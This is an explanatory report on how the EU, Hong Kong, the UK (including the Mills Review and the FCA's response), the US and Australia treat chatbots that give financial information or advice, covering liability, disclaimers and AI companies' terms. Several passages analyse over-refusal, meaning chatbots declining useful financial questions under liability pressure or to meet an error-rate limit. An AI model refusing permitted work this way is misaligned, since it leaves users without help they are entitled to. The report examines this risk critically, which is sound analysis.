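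The AI Act treats credit scoring much more strictly. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance count as high-risk. Their makers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027.

The difference exists because a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract. The person usually can't see how the score is calculated, and it may reproduce past discrimination. An assistant's answer decides nothing by itself, because the customer can check it or ignore it.

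The distinction between explaining a lending policy and evaluating an applicant is reasonable, but a wrong explanation can also keep someone from getting a loan. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a self-employed woman that the bank lends only to people with a salary. She doesn't apply, so she misses out on the loan just as she would if a scoring system had rejected her. The assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because it was explaining a policy, not evaluating her. If the bank let it estimate her chances from her income and debts, the rules could well apply.

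Older EU rules cover the content of the answers. Investment firms, for example, must give clients information that is fair, clear and not misleading. Since June 2026, consumers who buy financial services at a distance have also had a right to reach a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain the contract. That right would help the self-employed woman only if she suspected the answer was wrong.

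EU customers will find it hard to claim from the maker of the model. New product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a purely financial loss such as an unexpected exit charge.

### Hong Kong's checks on accuracy

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has gone further on accuracy than the British, American or EU regulators. Its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models applies to the investment firms it licenses. The SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses. For these, firms have to validate the model, keep monitoring it, and have a person review its output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. Firms also have to test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and tell clients that they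 are dealing with AI whose output may be wrong. The testing has to cover the whole system, including retrieval.

A question about a fee would usually fall outside the high-risk group, unless the answer was part of a recommendation. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued its own guidance for banks in August 2024. The authority expects banks to keep a person in control during the early stages of using generative AI with customers, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. Neither regulator sets a maximum error rate.

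Human review before every answer would also make a live chat much slower and more expensive. A firm might then use the assistant only for simple information, or approve drafts too quickly. The SFC's rule is therefore easier to justify for a recommendation about someone's savings than for a question about branch opening hours, and the SFC limits it accordingly.

### Penalties so far

No regulator or court in these places appears to have publicly penalised a financial firm because a generative AI assistant gave a customer a false answer. The nearest cases concern what firms said about their technology. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false or misleading claims about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in its investment models when it didn't.

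An older case is more like the misstated fee. Wealthfront, an automated investment adviser, told clients that it would monitor their accounts for trades that could undo a tax benefit. It didn't, and such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the tax strategy. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in 2018. The company wrote the false statement itself, so the case doesn't show how the SEC would treat a sentence that a model made up once.

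The lack of penalties is weak evidence that assistants are accurate, because most individual losses are small and a bank that refunds £900 has no reason to publicise it.

### Whether general duties are enough

Supporters of the FCA's approach can point to the £900 claim, which the existing rules handle without any definition of AI. General duties also continue to apply as the technology changes. A rule written in 2022 for scripted chatbots would have been outdated by 2024. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that the trade body's members are divided even over guidance. Some favour non-binding examples for particular situations, while others worry that clarification could lead to prescriptive rules.

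One argument for an accuracy standard is that compensation helps only customers who notice an error and trace it to the assistant. The self-employed woman who never applied, for example, will not complain. Firms also publish so little about their error rates that neither customers nor competitors can tell a careful bank from a careless one. General duties leave each firm to decide how much accuracy is reasonable, and a firm under pressure to cut call-centre costs has a motive to choose a low standard.

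A single maximum error rate would have its own problems. The Korean and Saturn tests produced very different figures partly because they counted omissions differently, so a regulator would first have to specify how answers are marked. It would also have to count needless refusals, or a bank could meet the standard by declining every difficult question. A 1% limit would also count a wrong opening hour the same as a wrong exit charge. If a bank answered 200,000 questions about charges a year, a 1% error rate would mean 2,000 wrong answers, and each customer who lost money would still deserve compensation.

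Measurement itself is not a serious obstacle. If an assistant got 1% of charges wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 answers would contain no errors is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. A bank that checked 300 answers about charges and found no mistakes could therefore be fairly confident that its error rate was below 1%. An expert who took five minutes over each answer would need 25 hours, which even a small bank could afford.

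Requiring firms to measure their assistants' error rates seems more useful than setting one limit for all of them. Firms would sample real answers on the subjects where mistakes cost most, have experts mark them by a common scheme, and report the results to the FCA. The FCA could probably ask for much of this under the Consumer Duty, which already requires firms to monitor outcomes. In *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*, the law firm BCLP expects rules to tighten gradually, particularly on consumer protection and on whether outsiders can audit a system. With comparable figures from several banks, the FCA could judge whether a 3% error rate on exit charges was normal or a sign of neglect. Neither the FCA nor the banks' senior managers can easily do that now.

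## General-purpose chatbots and the limits of financial regulation

The mortgage customer could recover her £900 loss because the wrong exit charge came from her own bank's assistant. If ChatGPT had given her the same wrong figure of £3,600 for leaving her fixed-rate deal, she would have lost the same amount, but its maker, OpenAI, is not an authorised financial firm. FCA rules wouldn't require OpenAI to answer her complaint within eight weeks. The Financial Ombudsman Service couldn't take her case, and neither could the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays claims against authorised firms that have failed.

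She could still sue. UK consumer law requires companies to provide paid services with reasonable care, so a subscriber might have a claim under her contract. But she would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, which is hard because every language model makes some mistakes. A free user would probably have to claim for negligent misstatement, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the English precedent for such claims, the claimant lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". Chatbot companies publish similar warnings, so few people would go to court over £900.

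In both versions of the example, the customer receives a wrong figure for the charge, which is information rather than advice. The bank has to put its error right because the FCA's rules cover what authorised lenders tell customers about their mortgages. Most of the argument about chatbots is over whether their recommendations cross the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't. Treating those recommendations as regulated advice would not help this customer, because ChatGPT only gave her a figure.

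### The UK test for regulated advice

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. An order made under the Act defines one such activity, advising on investments. In outline, an answer falls within it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The answer concerns a type of investment that the order covers, such as a share, a fund, a personal pension or an insurance policy. Ordinary savings accounts are not covered.
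- It concerns a particular investment. "Buy this oil company's shares" qualifies, but "buy shares in oil companies" doesn't.
- It gives a view on the merits of buying, selling or keeping the investment. Facts alone are not enough.
- The person receiving it is an investor or a potential investor, or is acting for one.
- Whoever gives the advice is in the business of doing so.
- The activity takes place in the UK, and no exclusion applies.

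The FCA's perimeter guidance lists interactive software among the ways of giving advice, so a chatbot's answers are not exempt from regulation just because software generates them.

Separate tests determine whether advice on mortgages and debts is regulated. Advising a borrower on paying off a particular credit card debt can be a regulated activity even if the advice doesn't recommend a product. Chatbot advice on which card someone in arrears should pay first may therefore be closer to the regulatory perimeter than a recommendation of a savings account.

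Suppose a self-employed woman of 42 has £40,000 in an old pension and asks a chatbot three questions. Pension A charges 0.45% a year and Pension B charges 0.75%.

| Prompt | Answer | Particular product? | View on its merits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a personal pension?" | It explains how contributions, tax relief and withdrawals work. | No | No |
| "How do Pension A and Pension B compare?" | A would cost her £180 a year and B £300. B offers more funds. | Yes | No |
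| "Which pension should I choose?" | "Move your £40,000 to Pension A." | Yes | Yes |

The first answer is plainly information. The second is too, as long as the chatbot presents the facts evenly. If it mentioned only the facts that favoured A, the answer could amount to advice, because it would steer her towards A. Adding "so A is the better choice" would also make it advice.

The third answer meets the first four conditions, but the same prompt can produce an answer that doesn't. If the chatbot replied that a cheap pension invested in global shares would suit her, it would be giving an opinion on her situation without recommending a particular product. The legal status of a conversation can therefore change from one sentence to the next, and the company can't predict it from the question alone.

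The test for investment advice is in one way stricter for OpenAI than for a bank. Since 2018, most authorised firms have counted as advising on investments only when they make a personal recommendation, meaning one they present as suitable for the customer or base on her circumstances. A company without authorisation still faces the wider test, which can cover "Pension A is a good buy" even if the chatbot has no information about the customer.

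### Whether chatbots already give regulated advice

The FCA holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Gareth Fatchett, a lawyer at FS Legal Solicitors, disputes the first point in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing that it deserves serious scrutiny. He describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and also acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

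The wording of the law partly supports this argument. "Move your £40,000 to Pension A" is a view on the merits of a particular investment whether it comes from an adviser's software or a general-purpose chatbot. The UK regulates activities, and Mills points out that the FCA can regulate an activity even if a dentist carries it on, so being general-purpose does not in itself exempt a chatbot.

The business condition is the main obstacle, because a company whose chatbot does thousands of other things is not obviously in the business of advising on investments. But if one in a hundred of the roughly 10 million UK adults who have used AI for their finances were recommended a particular investment, that would be 100,000 people, far more than most advice firms serve. How a company earns its money may also matter. Mills warns that subscription tiers, referral arrangements and paid placement could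 establish services that resemble regulated ones before oversight adapts. If a pension provider paid a chatbot company for each new customer, the company would find it harder to argue that it was not in the business of recommending pensions, and rules on arranging deals and on financial promotions might also apply.

The law exempts some advice from financial regulation when the company doesn't give it from a permanent place of business in the UK, provided that the customer approached the company and it hadn't solicited her unlawfully. An American AI company could try to rely on this exemption, although an office in London might weaken its case.

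If Fatchett is right, a company could face serious consequences, because carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence. A court could also order compensation in some cases. But the woman in the example still couldn't go to the ombudsman, whose compulsory powers would cover only answers the company gave while it was authorised.

### The Mills Review's recommendations

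The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, did not settle whether chatbots already give regulated advice. Its first recommendation was that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose language models outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months (between early October 2026 and early January 2027). The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, overstates this recommendation. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that the Review considers the basis of the perimeter broadly sound and doesn't itself recommend extending it now.

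Mills wants the FCA to examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts, what harm results, and how the chatbots affect competition. Lawyers would examine how the boundary between advice and guidance applies in a conversation, and whether these chatbots meet the business condition. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave both as they are.

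After that, Mills proposes that the FCA act in stages, starting by monitoring how far people rely on AI and talking to the companies about their plans. If it found harm, it could intervene in particular activities, for example through the Designated Activities Regime. Under this regime, the Treasury can subject an activity to FCA rules without requiring every company involved to become fully authorised. The rules might require chatbots to disclose paid placements or keep records of product recommendations. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking the government for stronger powers, including direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the Competition and Markets Authority currently enforces.

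The seventh recommendation, the AI service run in the public interest, would offer an alternative to commercial chatbots without requiring anyone to decide whether those chatbots give advice. The other five recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) cover coordination between regulators, more autonomous systems, the FCA's AI Lab, the foundations for AI agents and the FCA's own use of AI in supervision.

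### The FCA's response

The FCA responded on 19 October in Rusu's speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Rusu said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes, which did not identify the seventh. The seventh seems most likely to be the public-interest service, because providing free guidance is the job of the Money and Pensions Service, which runs MoneyHelper, but it could also be the perimeter review. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes Rusu as saying that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear".

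Grice reports that Rusu asked AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to help consumers understand the limits of their models' financial information. The request had no deadline. Rusu also wanted major incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA would then learn more about authorised firms, but a company outside the regulatory perimeter would have no duty to report that its chatbot had given thousands of people the wrong pension limit.

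Sara Woodroffe told Professional Adviser that the FCA doesn't plan to press for new legislation either. This fits Mills's short-term advice, since clearer guidance needs no new law. It is harder to reconcile with the long-term advice to consider seeking new powers, because the FCA can't give itself powers that Parliament has reserved for the Treasury or another regulator.

### Equal treatment and the risk of refusals

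Regulated firms complain that their new competitors don't have to follow the same rules. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the proposed work on the regulatory perimeter as a way to maintain "a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. The law firm TLT also sees competitive tension between the two groups in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

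Targeted support shows why firms object. This permission lets an authorised firm make a recommendation to a group of customers who share characteristics, such as people of a similar age who hold all their savings in cash. A chatbot can respond to one person's income, debts and plans without any permission. Its provider can therefore offer a more personal answer than the authorised firm, but may have fewer duties to the user.

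Equal treatment could mean giving chatbot users more protection or relaxing the rules for firms. Relaxing them would please firms but leave more customers unprotected. Greg Davies of the behavioural finance company Oxford Risk gives a reason for caution in the same article, arguing that AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client. A bank is likely to have more of the relevant facts than a chatbot that has only what the user has typed.

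The main argument against full regulation is that chatbots would start refusing to answer useful questions. In a 2023 discussion paper, the FCA and the Treasury reported that authorised firms had similarly held back from supporting customers because they feared straying into regulated advice.

The threshold rule, which weighs the gain from a right answer against the loss from a wrong one, shows why an AI company might be even more cautious. The customer might value a right answer at £10, but the company might earn only 2p from it. If the company had to pay £900 for each wrong answer, its threshold would be

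$$\frac{900}{900+0.02}\approx 99.998\%$$

A company liable for its chatbot's wrong answers would refuse to answer unless it expected fewer than about one error in 45,000 answers. Not every wrong answer leads to a claim, so the company could actually tolerate a higher error rate, and it might accept some losses to keep its subscribers. But liability would still make the company more cautious than the customer would want, because the company bears the loss and receives only a small part of the benefit.

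This is a good argument against making AI companies liable for every financial answer, but a weaker one against regulating recommendations of particular products. Under such regulation, a chatbot could still explain how pensions work, compare charges and list questions to ask a provider. The woman with £40,000 would lose only the final recommendation to choose Pension A. A clear rule might even reduce needless refusals, because companies would know that definitions and even-handed comparisons were safe.

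### Whether people heed disclaimers

People rarely read warnings in terms of service. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of them spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part. A financial disclaimer therefore needs to appear in the conversation itself.

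Visible warnings can also fail if they are too mild. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested advertisements for investment funds with high past returns. The standard American warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results had no effect on people's willingness to invest or on the returns they expected. A blunter warning that high returns generally don't last worked much better. "AI can make mistakes" resembles the first warning because it states a general truth that most users already know.

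The wording of a warning also mattered in an experiment with a fictional AI search engine. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the search engine's help. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Unlike a permanent notice below the text box, a warning attached to a doubtful answer can show people which answers to check, but it helps only if the model tends to express doubt when it is wrong.

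Disclaimers can also put people off correct answers. A saver might ignore a correct pension limit because of a warning, and would be no better off than if they had believed a wrong one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems with a language model's help. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

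None of these experiments tested a chatbot's financial answer with real money at stake, so they can't predict how much a given disclaimer would reduce losses. They do suggest that the FCA should ask for something more specific than "this is not financial advice". For the saver who exceeded her pension allowance, the most useful addition would have been to ask, "Have you already taken taxable income from a pension? If so, your limit may be only £10,000." If the chatbot makes a recommendation, the warning could explain that she can't go to the ombudsman if the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

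Consistent warnings may be difficult to achieve without a rule. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% among models from 2022 to just under 1% among those from 2025. The companies were free to drop these warnings as their models changed, and they could do the same with financial warnings.

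A disclaimer can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If a user doesn't notice it and loses money, the company can cite it in its defence, as the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*. UK courts can now disregard unfair terms and notices in consumer dealings, but a prominent warning is easier to defend than a hidden one. Clearer disclaimers might therefore prevent some losses but make it harder for users to recover the money they do lose.

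### What AI companies' terms provide

As of late 2025, the large AI companies' terms already told users not to rely on their chatbots for financial decisions. The companies revise these terms often.

OpenAI's terms of use told users not to treat the output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibited providing "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. An earlier version had explicitly mentioned tailored financial advice. After some news reports took the revision to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health and legal questions, OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, so the policy restricted how people could use ChatGPT without stopping it from answering.

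Anthropic's consumer terms went further by prohibiting users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities or to receive advice about financial products. They also stated that Anthropic was not a registered investment adviser. Under a literal reading, someone who chose a pension on Claude's recommendation broke the terms. Claude still answered such questions, and in the University of Georgia study it recommended a specific sum for an emergency fund.

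Anthropic's usage policy listed finance, including investment advice, as a high-risk use of Claude. A business whose Claude-based service gave financial advice to consumers had to have a qualified professional review the advice first and had to disclose that it was using AI. For a UK bank, these contractual requirements would be stricter than the FCA's rules, which don't require a person to check every recommendation.

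In its additional terms for generative AI, Google told users not to rely on it for financial or other professional advice and described content on those subjects as informational only. A separate policy prohibited misleading claims of expertise in areas such as finance.

These terms do more to determine who bears a loss than to prevent it. OpenAI's American terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a free user $100. UK law would not let a company exclude all liability for a paid service it provided carelessly, but a customer would have to go to court to challenge a cap on the amount.

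The terms also don't settle whether an answer is regulated advice, because that depends on what the company does. A company that repeatedly recommended particular pensions could not avoid the law by stating in its terms that it was not an adviser, though it might still use that statement as evidence that advising was not its business.

### The United States and Australia

American law uses similar criteria but draws the boundary differently. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Securities include shares and most investment funds, but not ordinary bank accounts or mortgages. SEC staff count some general recommendations as advice, such as whether to invest in shares at all.

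The Act excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a chatbot that tailors its recommendation to a user's age and savings. A paid subscription may well count as compensation, so the business condition would again be the most open to dispute.

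Classifying chatbot companies as advisers would give American users only limited remedies under the Investment Advisers Act. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can't sue for damages under the Act. They can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return the fees, which for a chatbot might be a few months' subscription. To recover an investment loss, they would need another law, such as state negligence or consumer protection law.

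Australia has a wider definition. Financial product advice there is a recommendation or opinion that is intended to influence a decision about a financial product or class of products, or that people could reasonably regard as having that aim. Bank deposits count as financial products.

| Answer | UK | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pension is a way to save for retirement." | Information | Information | Information |
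| "Funds that track shares worldwide would suit you." | Usually outside the test | Can be advice about securities | Financial product advice |
| "Buy Fund A." | Advice on an investment | Advice about a security | Financial product advice |
| "Open Savings Account B." | Outside the test | Outside the Advisers Act | Financial product advice |

The table covers only the content of the answers. In all three countries, the company needs authorisation, registration or a licence only if its business also meets certain conditions.

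Australian law treats advice as personal if the provider has considered the customer's objectives, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so. Personal advice carries stricter duties. In 2021 the High Court applied this test to Westpac, a bank whose staff had phoned customers and encouraged them to move their pension savings into its accounts. The staff said at the start of the calls that everything they discussed would be general, but the court held that they had given personal advice because customers could reasonably expect the bank to have considered their circumstances.

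A chatbot that asks for someone's age, income and pension balance could be giving personal advice, even if it displays a disclaimer saying it isn't. But the user might have no ombudsman to complain to. Australian firms licensed to serve retail customers must join the national complaints scheme, while an unlicensed company is unlikely to be a member.
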